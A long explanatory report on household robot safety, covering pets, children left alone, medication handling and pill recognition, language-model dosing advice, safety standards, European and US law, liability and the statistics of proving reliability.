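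*Cat Royale*, a project by artists and researchers at the University of Nottingham, put three cats in a room with a robot arm for six hours a day over 12 days, and the arm offered them toys. The team designed the room around the cats, with places to hide and watch from, and people supervised the arm throughout. The project shows that cats can live alongside a moving robot under close supervision, but three cats are too few to predict how another cat would react. A household can give a cat similar places to retreat, such as a high shelf or a room that the robot never enters.

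Pets also interfere with the robot. A cat may sleep on the charging dock, and a dog may run between a humanoid's legs while the robot is carrying a jug. Unlike a guest, the dog won't move when asked. If the robot waits and the dog stays, the robot should take another route or leave the job unfinished. It should never push the animal with its foot.

The best-known accident with a robot vacuum was more messy than dangerous. In 2016 Jesse Newton, a father in Arkansas, described how his Roomba had run over his puppy's droppings during the night and spread them across the floors and furniture. The vacuum had worked correctly except that it couldn't identify what it was cleaning up. A spokesman for iRobot told the Guardian that the company saw this often. Five years later iRobot released a model with a camera that recognises solid droppings, and promised to replace any unit that failed to avoid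 them. A humanoid could make a worse mistake by wiping up the mess and then using the same cloth on the kitchen table, so it should ask for help with any mess it can't identify and set aside anything that has touched the mess.

### A six-year-old alone

Suppose the toddler's older sister is six. Her father has taken the toddler and the dog to a neighbour's flat, expecting to be back in five minutes, and soup is warming on the hob. The girl tells the robot she is hungry and asks it to bring her a bowl.

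The robot first has to find out whether an adult is at home. It shouldn't conclude from an empty kitchen that nobody is, since a parent could be in the shower. It can call out, "Is there a grown-up at home?" If no adult answers, it should phone the father at once, because he may have forgotten the soup.

While it waits, the robot may ask the girl about things only she knows, such as whether anything hurts or which story she would like to hear. It should not ask her to judge a danger or give permission. "Is the soup cool enough?" is a bad question because a hungry child may say yes even if it isn't. The robot should act immediately on any answer that suggests danger and verify any answer that suggests safety, so it should check the hob even if she says it is off. It should also avoid questions that suggest their own answer, such as "You're all right, aren't you?", since the children in Vollmer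 and colleagues' experiment often went along with robots even when they could see that the robots were wrong.

Similarly, the robot should obey only some of the child's orders. She may always tell it to stop, move away, be quiet or call someone, but she may not start a task that involves walking or handling objects near her, or relax a rule her parents have set.

| What the girl says | What the robot should do |
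|---|---|
| "Stop!" or "Go away!" | Obey at once, then keep still or back off slowly |
| "Call Grandma." | Call her, if she is on the family's list of contacts |
| "Bring me the soup." | Refuse, and tell her that Dad is on his way or that it is calling him |
| "Get my bear off the top shelf." | Offer to do it when an adult is back, and tell her not to climb |
| "Someone's at the door." | Leave the door closed and tell a parent |
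| "Don't tell Dad I spilled it." | Make no promise |

The soup needs an exception because leaving the hob on would be more dangerous than moving slowly across the kitchen. If the father doesn't answer promptly, the robot should ask the girl to sit at the table, check where she is, and turn off the heat. It shouldn't try to move the pan. If she comes closer, it should stop and ask her to move back, unless the soup is about to burn.

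Some events require an adult within seconds. These include an injury, smoke, something swallowed, a stranger trying to get in, and the girl leaving the flat. If her father doesn't pick up, the robot should try the next person on the list. If the danger is serious, it should call the emergency services without waiting to reach everyone. While it calls, it should tell her in short sentences what to do. It shouldn't grab her to stop her leaving, because a grip strong enough to hold a struggling child could break her arm.

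A remote operator is a poor substitute for a parent when a child is home alone, because the company would be letting a stranger see, speak and handle things in the home through the robot. Except in an emergency, an operator should connect only if a parent has approved that session. Any operator who connects should have passed the same checks as nursery workers, and the parent should be able to watch the session and end it.

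The simplest policy would be to ban household robots from operating near unsupervised children, and there are good reasons for it. Children can't consent to the risk, the contact limits weren't set for them, and nobody has shown that a humanoid can reliably detect a crouching toddler. A ban would also discourage parents from using the robot as a babysitter, which they may be tempted to do if it seems to cope for a few minutes.

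A total ban on operating around unsupervised children would be more disruptive than it first appears. Children are often alone in a room for a few minutes while a parent cooks or answers the door, so the robot would keep stopping, even if that meant leaving soup on the hob. If "operating" included listening and calling, the ban would also remove the robot's most useful functions when a child is in trouble.

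A narrower ban keeps most of the benefit. Without a supervising adult, the robot should not walk or use its arms in a room with a young child, except to end a danger greater than the risk of moving. It may still talk, listen and call for help. It can also fold laundry behind a closed door, as long as it stops if the door opens. Most of its other work can wait for school hours or the evening. Families who spend the whole day at home with a toddler will lose the most, even though they could most use the help, but their loss is smaller than the harm from one serious collision.

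The rule should depend on detecting an adult, because a robot that restricts itself only when it sees a child will fail whenever it misses one. In a home where children live or visit, the robot should stay in restricted mode until an adult in the room says they are watching, and return to it when that adult leaves. Parents will find this tiresome, and some will say they are watching when they aren't. Makers could relax the rule for particular ages and tasks once tests show that the robot stops in time for child-sized dummies that are standing, crouching, or half hidden.

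## Medication

A household robot can put a toddler at risk of poisoning by leaving a pill organiser on a low shelf, even if it never collides with her. Medicines are small and light, often have no label outside their box, and may take hours to take effect. Helping with them is also one of the most useful things a robot could do for someone who forgets doses.

### Five jobs

A robot might help with medicines in five ways, which differ in risk.

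| Job | Serious mistake | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding someone to take a dose | Reminding her to take a medicine that her doctor has stopped | On sale, in phone apps and dispensers |
| Fetching a container | Bringing the wrong box | Laboratory demonstrations |
| Identifying a loose pill | Naming a different drug | Apps and chatbots attempt it, unreliably |
| Dispensing a dose | Giving the wrong drug or a second dose | On sale as automatic dispensers; research for robots with hands |
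| Tidying a room where medicines lie | Throwing them away or putting them within a child's reach | Makers sell humanoids for tidying, but seem to have published no tests with medicines |

Dispensing is the riskiest job because the person swallows what the robot gives them. But tidying needs attention first, because a robot clearing a table may handle medicines even though nobody asked it to.

Automatic dispensers avoid the hardest part of the work, which is recognising tablets. Suzuki, Takahashi and Tofukuji (2024) tested a Japanese dispenser called Fookkun in *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home*. The machine holds a roll of small bags into which someone has already sorted the tablets, one dose per bag.

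Robots are less advanced at fetching medication. In *Assist-As-Needed* (Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues, 2025), Pepper, a wheeled robot with a tablet computer on its chest, led people to a pill bottle and pointed at it. Twelve healthy adults took an average of 29.7 seconds to find the bottle this way, and 91.8 seconds when they searched by themselves but could ask the robot for hints. They did the unguided search first, so practice may explain part of the difference, although the researchers moved the bottle between searches. The bottle was empty, and the task ended when the participant opened the cap. Pepper's software looked for a pill bottle, but the paper doesn't describe any check of whose bottle it was or what it contained.

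### A dose from start to finish

To give a dose safely, a robot has to get five things right and then find out whether the person took it.

| Step | What the robot needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Right person | A face, a voice or a personal code | Two sisters look alike, or a guest answers to the wrong name |
| Right medicine | The barcode on the package and a current prescription list | Someone has decanted the pills, two boxes look alike, or the doctor changed the prescription yesterday |
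| Right amount | The strength on the label and a count of the tablets | One tablet hides another, or the pharmacy now supplies a stronger tablet |
| Right time | A clock and a log of earlier doses | The person has already taken a dose from her handbag |
| Right route | The instructions on the label | Ear drops and eye drops come in similar bottles |
| Taken | A sensor in the lid, a camera or the person's answer | She opens the lid but doesn't swallow the tablet |

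A robot can't be certain from a pill organiser whether a person has taken her dose, because the tablets may have been removed but not swallowed, or she may have taken her dose straight from the box. So it should never offer a dose just because it has no record of an earlier one. After a hospital stay, it should treat its prescription list as out of date until a pharmacist or nurse confirms it.

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose a robot gets the person right in 99 percent of rounds, the medicine in 99 percent and the time in 99.5 percent. If these errors are independent and nobody checks the robot's work, the chance that all three are right is

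0.99 × 0.99 × 0.995 = 0.975

At two medication rounds a day, the robot would do 730 a year and get about 18 wrong. To average one error in ten years, it would have to get each step right about 99.995 percent of the time.

If the person checks her tablets and catches nine errors in ten, about two a year remain. However, someone who trusts the robot may stop checking. Errors can also come in runs, because if someone fills the organiser wrongly on Sunday, all 14 rounds that week may be wrong. Many single errors do no lasting harm, but methotrexate, a drug that people with arthritis usually take once a week, can kill someone who takes it every day by mistake.

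### Recognising pills

Current software is far from 99.995 percent accurate at recognising medicines. *Code-Based Versus AutoML Methods for Pill Recognition in Clinical Settings* (Ashraf, Rádli and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems trained on up to 26,880 photographs of 30 medicines common in Hungary. The test photographs mostly showed single pills in compartmented boxes, much like the organiser on the kitchen table. When these photographs matched the training conditions, the fully trained systems were right 81 to 92 percent of the time. On photographs that pharmacists took in three hospitals, accuracy ranged from 21 to 90 percent. Even at 92 percent, a robot that had to identify one pill per round would fail about 60 times a year.

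Failing to recognise a pill is safer than confidently naming the wrong drug, because a robot can ask someone about a pill it doesn't recognise but won't ask when it is confident. Amazon's system rarely named the wrong medicine but missed up to 74 percent of the pills in some tests.

A robot with a prescription list has an easier task than one that must identify an unknown pill, because it only needs to check whether the pill matches the one it expects. If it makes a recognition error, it will usually ask a needless question, but it may accept a wrong pill that looks like the right one. Similar pills often differ only in the letters or numbers stamped on them. The tablet sorter in *CNN-Based Automatic Tablet Classification Using a Vibration-Controlled Bowl Feeder* was 88.8 percent accurate overall, but up to 55 percent of its answers were wrong when a tablet lay face down or its stamp had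 worn away.

Software can use packaging to identify a medicine, but it can confuse packs that look alike. *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification* (2025) cites earlier software that recognised 96 percent of blister packs from the back. From the front, it confused packs such as those of Ritalin, a stimulant, and atenolol, a blood pressure drug. Scanning a barcode avoids this problem if the tablets are still in their original box.

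It is hard to know how well any of these systems would work in a home kitchen. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* (Sachin and Karthikeyan, 2026) reviewed 91 studies and found few tests on outside data, on medicines missing from the software's training data, or in patient care.

### Advice about doses

Someone with a headache may ask a household robot whether she can take another tablet. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 230 such questions about paracetamol (acetaminophen) and ibuprofen. The correct answer to each was yes, no, or that the question left out something important. The models were right 45 to 62 percent of the time, while always answering no would have scored 50 percent. They approved between 14 and 61 percent of the doses that the benchmark's rules prohibit. GPT-4o-mini accepted 2,000 milligrams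 of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within the daily limit of 4,000, though the limit for a single dose was 1,000.

The researchers tried two remedies. Telling the models to check the strength, the timing and any missing information reduced wrong approvals for all eight models. With these instructions, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but it became so hesitant that it answered only 31 percent of the questions correctly. Giving the models the dosing rules improved accuracy for all eight, but six became worse at detecting missing information.

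The hesitant model is the better choice for a household robot. Saying "I can't tell, please ask a pharmacist" does little harm, though people may stop asking a robot that always says this. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

A robot could also avoid much of the problem by leaving the arithmetic to ordinary software. Kousar and colleagues tried a simple program that extracted doses and times from the questions and applied fixed rules. It could process only 38 questions and got about a third of those right, because people describe their doses in many ways. A robot that logs each dose when it is taken has less to extract. It could use a language model for the conversation and a fixed program to apply the limits, and refuse to calculate when the log might be incomplete.

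Prescription medicines are harder, because the right dose depends on the patient's other illnesses and drugs. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a language model identified all the problems and the right responses for only 46.9 percent of the patients in England whose medicines it reviewed. *User Beware* (2026), on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, warns that a model may give meaningfully different answers when someone repeats a question. A household robot should therefore leave all decisions about prescription doses to the person's doctor or pharmacist.

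### Trials of dispensers and reminder robots

The evidence for simpler devices is better, although mixed. In *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults*, Salmensuu, Hyttinen-Huotari and colleagues (2025) examined 25 studies lasting from 10 days to 14 months, counting pre-sorted packages as dispensers. Sixteen studies found significant effects, mostly good. The researchers found moderate evidence for lower blood pressure and better long-term blood sugar, but no strong evidence for any benefit. They did not assess how closely people kept to their prescribed treatment (adherence).

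*Using Robots at Home to Support Patients With Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* randomly assigned 60 people with this lung disease to standard care, with or without a reminder robot at home for four months. Electronic recorders showed that the people with robots used their long-acting inhalers more regularly, but the two groups did not differ significantly in days spent in hospital. The reminders seem to have improved adherence, but a pilot of this size can't show whether that kept anyone healthier.

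Medication robots can also save carers' time. *Effect of robot for medication management on home care professionals' use* compared 64 home-care clients who received a robot with 46 who did not. Over two months, home visits to the first group fell by about 90 percent, and the staff time spent on medicines fell from 54 to 35 minutes after adjusting for the number of visits per day. The researchers did not assign clients at random, and time saved doesn't show that people took their tablets correctly. A nurse who visits less often also has fewer chances to notice that someone is confused or losing weight.

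### When someone refuses a dose

People sometimes decline a medicine after being reminded to take it. In *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010), the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson describe how they programmed a Nao robot to handle this situation by balancing three duties: ensuring that the patient benefits from the medicine, preventing harm from missing it, and respecting the patient's autonomy.

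An overseer, typically a doctor, tells the robot when a dose is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the greatest benefit expected from the dose and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses these values to track how well it is fulfilling each duty. Soon after a refusal, another reminder would mostly intrude on the patient, so the robot waits, then reminds her again as the possible harm grows. It emails the overseer only once she could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. If she refuses a painkiller, for example, the robot backs off, according to AZoRobotics.

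A learning program, not the Andersons, derived the rule for balancing the duties from cases in which people had already judged the right action. Under this rule, the robot challenges a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. This is better than an alarm that is equally insistent about every tablet, and the robot can give its reasons.

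The scheme has a serious gap, though, because the doctor enters the harm of missing the medicine but not the harm of taking it. A woman whose tablets make her too dizzy to climb the stairs has a good reason to refuse them, but the doctor has not given the robot a value for that harm.

She may also be refusing because the robot is wrong. Perhaps her doctor stopped the medicine last week, or she has already taken it, or the tablet used to be pink and is now white. A robot that treats refusal only as disobedience loses one of the best ways to catch its mistakes. It should ask her once why she is refusing and, if she agrees, pass her answer to her pharmacist.

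The Andersons also assume that the patient is a competent adult. Such a person generally has a legal right to refuse treatment, even if the refusal endangers her life, so the case for overriding her is weak. The scheme doesn't address the harder cases, in which the person's competence is in doubt. A robot can't reliably judge whether someone with dementia understands a decision, so it should accept the refusal for the moment and tell the carer named in the person's care plan.

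In four experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues, a total of 2,150 participants read about a doctor ordering a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants found this less acceptable from a robot nurse than from a human one, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's wishes. A household robot should never force a tablet on anyone, hide it in food or withhold other help until the person takes it.

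### Telling a relative or a doctor

If a patient misses a dose, Fookkun alerts a chosen contact, such as a son or daughter. This may reassure a daughter who lives far away but make her mother feel watched. Salmensuu and colleagues mention a trial of electronic monitoring in which six participants withdrew because they felt overly monitored.

The person who takes the medicine should decide in advance who may learn about a missed dose, for which medicines and after how long. A doctor or pharmacist is often the best first contact, because they can judge the risk and have a duty of confidentiality. But they may not read an email at night, so an urgent alert should go to someone who will answer. A relative usually needs to know only that a dose is overdue, not what it treats. If a mother later switches off the alerts to her daughter, the robot should tell the daughter that they have stopped, so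 that she doesn't assume her mother is taking every dose.

Buying the robot shouldn't give anyone access to information about another adult's medicines. A controlling partner could use a log of contraceptive pills or antidepressants against the person who takes them, so the owner's app shouldn't show that log. If someone is in immediate danger and can't answer, the robot doesn't need their permission to tell the emergency services which medicines they take.

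### When the law sees a medical device

A robot's legal status depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do, which regulators judge partly from the advertising. In the United States, a product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said it does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that simply prompts patients to follow a set dosing schedule.

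The FDA regulates as medical devices home systems that store a patient's prescribed medicines, let a health professional schedule doses remotely, and release and record each dose. A robot that did the same with its hands would probably count as a device too. A robot that advised a patient whether to take another dose might also count, because the legal exemption for software that supports medical decisions covers only tools for health professionals.

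The European Union also relies on the maker's intended purpose. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is generally in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale.

Ordinary fetching and tidying have no medical purpose, so a robot could throw away someone's heart tablets while tidying without coming under medical device laws. A maker might label its robot "not for medical use" to stay outside these laws, but the label would be hard to defend if the maker's advertisements showed the robot bringing an elderly man his pills.

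### The pill organiser on the table

Most medicine accidents involving children happen at home. *Evaluating the Characteristics and Outcomes of Acute Pharmaceutical Exposure in Children* covers 653 children treated at one emergency department after exposure to medicines between 2019 and 2023. Ninety-three percent of the exposures happened at home, and more than half the cases occurred between 4 p.m. and midnight. Children aged one to three were the largest group, at 39 percent, but the total also includes teenagers, some of whom may have taken the medicine deliberately. *Accidental Ingestion of Intoxications (Drugs and Nondrug Materials) Among Pediatric Patients* covers 95 cases at two hospitals in Bahrain, all of them accidental. The median age was 2.7 years, and medicines caused about 56 percent of the cases. Both studies include only children taken to hospital, so they don't show how likely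 an accident is in any one home.

In the kitchen, the robot should leave the organiser alone by default. While the toddler is across the room and the adults are at the table, it can clear the plates and the jug and wipe around the organiser. The robot should never open, refill or empty the organiser, or throw away anything that might be medicine. If it finds a loose tablet, it must not guess which compartment the tablet came from.

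A household robot must ask for help when a toddler could reach a medication organiser. It can ask everyone in the room, "Could someone put this box out of the toddler's reach?", so it doesn't have to touch the organiser itself.

The robot may act if the toddler is heading for the organiser and no adult responds at once. If the lids are closed and the robot can keep its arm clear of her, it should lift the organiser to a high place the household chose in advance. If a lid is open, lifting the organiser could scatter tablets across the floor, so the robot should slide it slowly to the middle of the table and keep calling for an adult. The robot must then tell the adults where the organiser is, and repeat this at the next reminder, because the person who takes the tablets will look for the organiser in its usual place.

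The robot must call for urgent help if the toddler has a tablet in her mouth, or if she is holding the organiser and tablets are missing. It should shout for the adults and phone a poison centre without waiting for symptoms. If she has collapsed, is having a seizure, is struggling to breathe or won't wake up, it should call the emergency services first. It shouldn't reach into her mouth or tell anyone to make her vomit. It should report which compartments are empty and what was in them according to the prescription list, and warn that the list may be wrong. It should call even if the missing tablets might only be under the table, because a delay could kill her and a needless call takes only a few minutes.

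## Safety standards, liability and proof of reliability

A maker can promise that its robot will leave a pill organiser alone, but a parent has no safe way to test that promise at home. Families have to rely on safety standards, liability laws and evidence from robots already in use, none of which yet fits household humanoids well.

### The standard for personal care robots

The main safety standard for robots that help people outside factories and hospitals is ISO 13482. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers robots that do tasks for people, physically support them or carry them. It excludes toys, medical devices and anything that travels faster than 20 kilometres an hour. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it.

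A maker that follows the standard lists its robot's hazards, then estimates how severe and how likely each harm would be. The maker first tries to remove each hazard through design, then adds protective devices, and uses warnings only for any risk that remains. Finally, it checks that the measures work.

If the hazard is a robot holding a full jug above a toddler's head, the design step might limit how much the robot can lift and how fast it moves its arm. The protective device might be a sensor that stops the arm when something moves underneath. The warning would be a line in the manual about keeping children away, which does little to protect a toddler or a guest.

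The electronics behind a protective device must also be reliable enough for the danger it guards against. ISO 13849-1, a standard that ISO 13482 draws on, grades this reliability from a to e. At level d, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this from the known failure rates of sensors and relays, and from whether a backup circuit takes over when the first fails. They have no such figures for how often a neural network mistakes a child for an object.

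The 2014 edition deals mainly with harm to people, but it includes domestic animals and property "where appropriate", so the dog and the jug count. The next edition may give them less weight, because ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft that went to a vote that year, limits its scope "primarily to human safety".

The standard has a known gap in its figures for children. According to ISO, the introduction to the 2014 edition suggests that later editions might include fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women. The 2024 draft still warns makers to consider whether the numbers in some older standards suit children. One of those standards gives the speed at which engineers assume a person approaches when they place a light curtain, 1.6 metres per second.

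ISO confirmed the 2014 edition in 2020 and has since marked it for revision. In June 2026, ISO listed the final draft of the new edition as awaiting approval. It is unclear whether ISO has since published it.

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute, argues that the revision of ISO 13482 sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement, according to a summary of IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He is too harsh about test methods, since the 2024 draft has an annex on measuring braking distance and calls for makers to verify most of their protective measures. But ISO can't enforce anything, and under the companion document on test methods, manufacturers choose tests based on their own risk assessments, as BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* explains. Two robots could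 meet the standard after passing different tests.

The 2024 draft adds a clause on cybersecurity and data privacy, which the first edition lacked. It also has requirements for robots with several command devices. These requirements matter when an owner and a remote operator could both move the same arm. Both versions have a clause on autonomous decisions, but neither has one devoted to behaviour a robot has learned from data, or to when a robot should stop and ask for help.

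### Robots that fall between standards

A humanoid robot needs power to stay upright, but IEEE (2025), the engineering association, found that robot standards mostly assume robots that are fixed in place or stable without active balancing. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that must balance, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The new ISO 13482 will have clauses on stability, including while carrying loads, but the detailed rules for balancing robots may apply only to factories.

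| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 | Gap for a household humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, later all service robots | 2014 edition in force, final draft of the next awaiting approval in June | Nothing specific on learned behaviour or help requests |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots | Published | Written mainly for commercial and public spaces |
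| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in June | Excludes homes |
| IEC 63682 | Household appliances that use robotic technology | Draft, comments closed in July | May not cover robots under ISO 13482 |

More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for humanoid robots, and hope to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"* (2026). Many humanoids could be in homes by then.

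UL 3300, from the American safety organisation UL, began in 2020 as an outline dealing with movement, fire, electric shock and different kinds of users (UL, 2020). The full standard, UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), includes commercial robots that can keep working without help from trained people, which seems to leave out a robot like Tau's that needs a trained operator throughout. The standard also excludes robots that steady or move people at home. ULSE's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) gives restaurants, grocery stores and banks as typical settings. The published scopes of UL 3300 and ISO 25785-1 don't mention privacy, learned behaviour or help requests.

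IEC 63682 may be the most relevant standard because it deals with robotic appliances in homes and the dangers they pose to "all persons". VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists a draft that was open for objections until 15 July. An earlier proposal that seems to have led to it, BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, excluded robots covered by ISO 13482. If the final standard keeps that exclusion, manufacturers will have to work out which standard applies to a humanoid that loads a dishwasher. IEC 62849 describes how to measure the performance of wheeled household robots but sets no safety requirements, according to iTeh Standards' *Performance evaluation methods of robots for household and similar use*.

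### European law

Standards gain force when laws refer to them. Four European laws that affect household robots take effect in stages between 2026 and 2028.

| Law | Key dates | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Security updates and prompt reports of attacks |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Compensation without proof of carelessness, including for faulty software |
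| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Safety requirements for machines, including some that learn |
| AI Act, as amended in 2026 | High-risk duties from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |

Of these laws, the Machinery Regulation comes closest to regulating how robots communicate with people. Where relevant, machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must respond to people appropriately and tell their operators, in a way they can understand, what they are going to do and why. This does not require a robot to ask before throwing out a mug. The regulation also requires an independent body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning. A maker could avoid that assessment by using conventional software for the safety functions, which would often be the better design. It is unclear whether a model that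 stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

The regulation might not apply to household humanoids, because it excludes appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them. A robot vacuum is clearly an appliance, but a 30-kilogram machine that walks and carries jugs is harder to classify. European authorities should settle this before such robots go on sale, because makers could otherwise choose the less demanding classification.

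The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI apply later, from August 2028, to AI in products that already come under certain EU safety laws. In general, such AI is high-risk only if the relevant law requires an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. A household robot could therefore escape these duties if its maker is allowed to assess it without an outside body.

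Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. This rule would cover a case like the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums, but might not have covered the DJI flaw, which attackers may never have used. From December 2027, makers must also provide security updates for the expected life of the product, normally at least five years.

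### The United States and Asia

No American agency has to approve a household robot before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) acts mainly afterwards. A company must tell the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The commission can then seek a recall. Its powers clearly cover a robot that a family buys, but they may be weaker for one that a cleaning company brings to the home and operates itself. No American state seems to have passed a safety law specifically for household humanoids.

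Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots in December 2026. It would require informed consent, automatic safeguards in private settings, deletion of data within set time limits and a tamper-proof identifier for each robot. A robot would also have to identify itself as a robot whenever it is switched on. The reported rules concern privacy and emotional dependence more than falls, collisions or calls for help.

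In South Korea, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in April 2026 that standards for household humanoids were still in development and that work had only just begun on a planned national certification centre. In Britain, Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* calls for the government to base safety rules for home robots on ISO 13482 and enforce them through legislation and certification.

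### Who pays for a broken heirloom

Suppose a robot clearing the table by itself drops its owner's porcelain bowl. Under the new Product Liability Directive, the owner has to show that the robot was defective, that the bowl broke and that the defect caused the breakage. She doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

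A robot that drops one bowl isn't necessarily defective, since people drop bowls too. The claimant's case is much stronger if the robot's hand opened in mid-air, because a court must presume a defect when an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The claimant can also ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the robot was defective. The maker can rebut both presumptions.

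The directive removes the old €500 threshold for damage to property, so even a cheap bowl counts. It also covers software faults introduced by an update, and a maker can't exclude this liability in its terms of sale. If the maker is outside the EU, the owner can claim against the importer. But compensation is mainly for material loss, and national law decides whether the owner gets anything for the bowl's sentimental value. The dinner guest has the same rights if the robot breaks her phone, even though she never signed a contract.

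If a remote operator was moving the arm, the owner would usually claim against the operator's employer, either for breach of contract or for the employee's carelessness. A person's clumsiness is not a defect in the robot, and the directive doesn't cover services as such. But if the operator dropped the bowl because the video froze, the fault may lie in the control system, and the owner might have a product claim.

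Liability is fairly simple with Tau, since the customer has paid for a cleaning and the company's employee broke something. With NEO, control can pass between the robot's software, a 1X employee and the owner within one evening. If the owner was piloting it herself and broke her guest's phone, she may have to pay. Liability then depends on a record of who or what controlled each arm at each moment. The maker holds that record, and the household should be able to download it.

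In the United States, courts decide claims over harm caused by household robots under state law. Most states hold makers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and hold employers liable for their employees' mistakes at work. Courts usually award the market value of a damaged object, though some allow more for an heirloom that has no real market. A maker's terms may limit what the buyer can claim or require arbitration, but they generally don't bind a guest who never accepted them.

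Few people will sue over a broken bowl. Makers could offer to pay for breakages up to a fixed sum, whether software or an employee was controlling the robot. This would avoid arguments about fault and give makers a financial reason to reduce breakages. People who are seriously injured would still need to go to court, and they would recover little if the maker was bankrupt and uninsured.

### What hours without an accident can prove

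Suppose that serious incidents happen independently at a constant average rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(no incidents) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a robot fleet runs for n hours without a serious incident, the 95 percent upper bound on its incident rate is about 3/n per hour. To show that a robot causes fewer than one serious incident per million hours, a maker therefore needs about 3 million hours without one. A fleet of 1,000 robots working four hours a day would take 750 days to reach that total. If one incident occurs, the bound rises to about 4.74/n, and the same fleet needs about 1,186 days in total.

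One incident per million hours is not an especially strict target. At that rate, a million household robots, each running four hours a day, would have four serious incidents a day. The test is still hard to pass. A robot with a true rate of one incident per 3 million hours, three times better than the target, has only a 37 percent chance of completing a 3-million-hour test without an incident.

A larger fleet would accumulate hours faster: 10,000 robots would take 75 days to reach 3 million. Chinese companies produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to an official cited by Global Times. But hours in a shop or a factory provide little evidence of how safe a robot is around toddlers.

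An average can also hide the risk in the most dangerous situations. If a toddler is within reach 2 percent of the time, 3 million hours without an incident include only 60,000 such hours. The upper bound for those hours alone is 50 incidents per million hours. A maker whose customers are mostly childless couples could have an excellent record but almost no evidence that its robots are safe around children.

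Software updates weaken the evidence further. If the maker changes the model every 30 days, 1,000 robots accumulate only 120,000 hours on each version, which gives an upper bound of 25 incidents per million hours. The maker can count earlier hours only if it has good reason to think the update didn't make the robot more dangerous. A changed planner may put the pill organiser somewhere new even if the arm moves as before. Updates can also make failures less independent, because a faulty release reaches every robot at about the same time.

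Makers can preserve some of the evidence by keeping the safety-critical parts separate and rarely changing them. If the software that limits speed and force stays the same, its record remains useful when the VLA changes. But the new VLA may put the robot into situations that this record doesn't cover. Tsai and colleagues point out that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied a particular rule, given the evidence at that moment.

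The calculation also assumes that the maker hears about every incident. If owners report only half of them, 3 million hours without a report count as only 1.5 million hours, and the 1,000 robots need 1,500 days. A maker can therefore make its robots appear safer by making incidents difficult to report.

### Other ways to build the case

Engineers can stage rare dangers in test homes, for example by sending a child-sized dummy across the robot's path in a mock kitchen. If the robot stops in all of 300 trials, they can be 95 percent confident that it fails to stop less than 1 percent of the time. At five minutes each, the trials take 25 hours.

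Engineers then have to connect such results to accidents in real homes. Suppose that a toddler crosses the robot's path once every ten hours, the robot fails to stop once in 1,000 times, and one failure in 20 causes a serious injury. The expected rate is

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 per hour

or five injuries per million hours, five times the target. These numbers are invented, but they show why a success rate of 99.9 percent may not be enough. The first and last factors are also hard to measure in a laboratory, so test homes need data from real households.

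Tests should vary what makes a situation dangerous. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the instruction, the lamp and the pitcher the same and changing only whether the lamp's cord would pull the pitcher over when the robot moves the lamp. A robot that behaves identically in both cases has not taken the cord into account. The maker should not know the exact arrangements in advance, or it may train the robot to pass those particular tests.

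Simulation costs less than physical testing, and engineers can repeat a fall a million times without hurting anyone. It is the best way to find faults early and to compare an update with the previous version. It is weaker as proof of reliability, because a simulator contains only the dangers that somebody has modelled. If a real floor is more slippery than the programmers assumed, more simulated hours won't reveal the danger.

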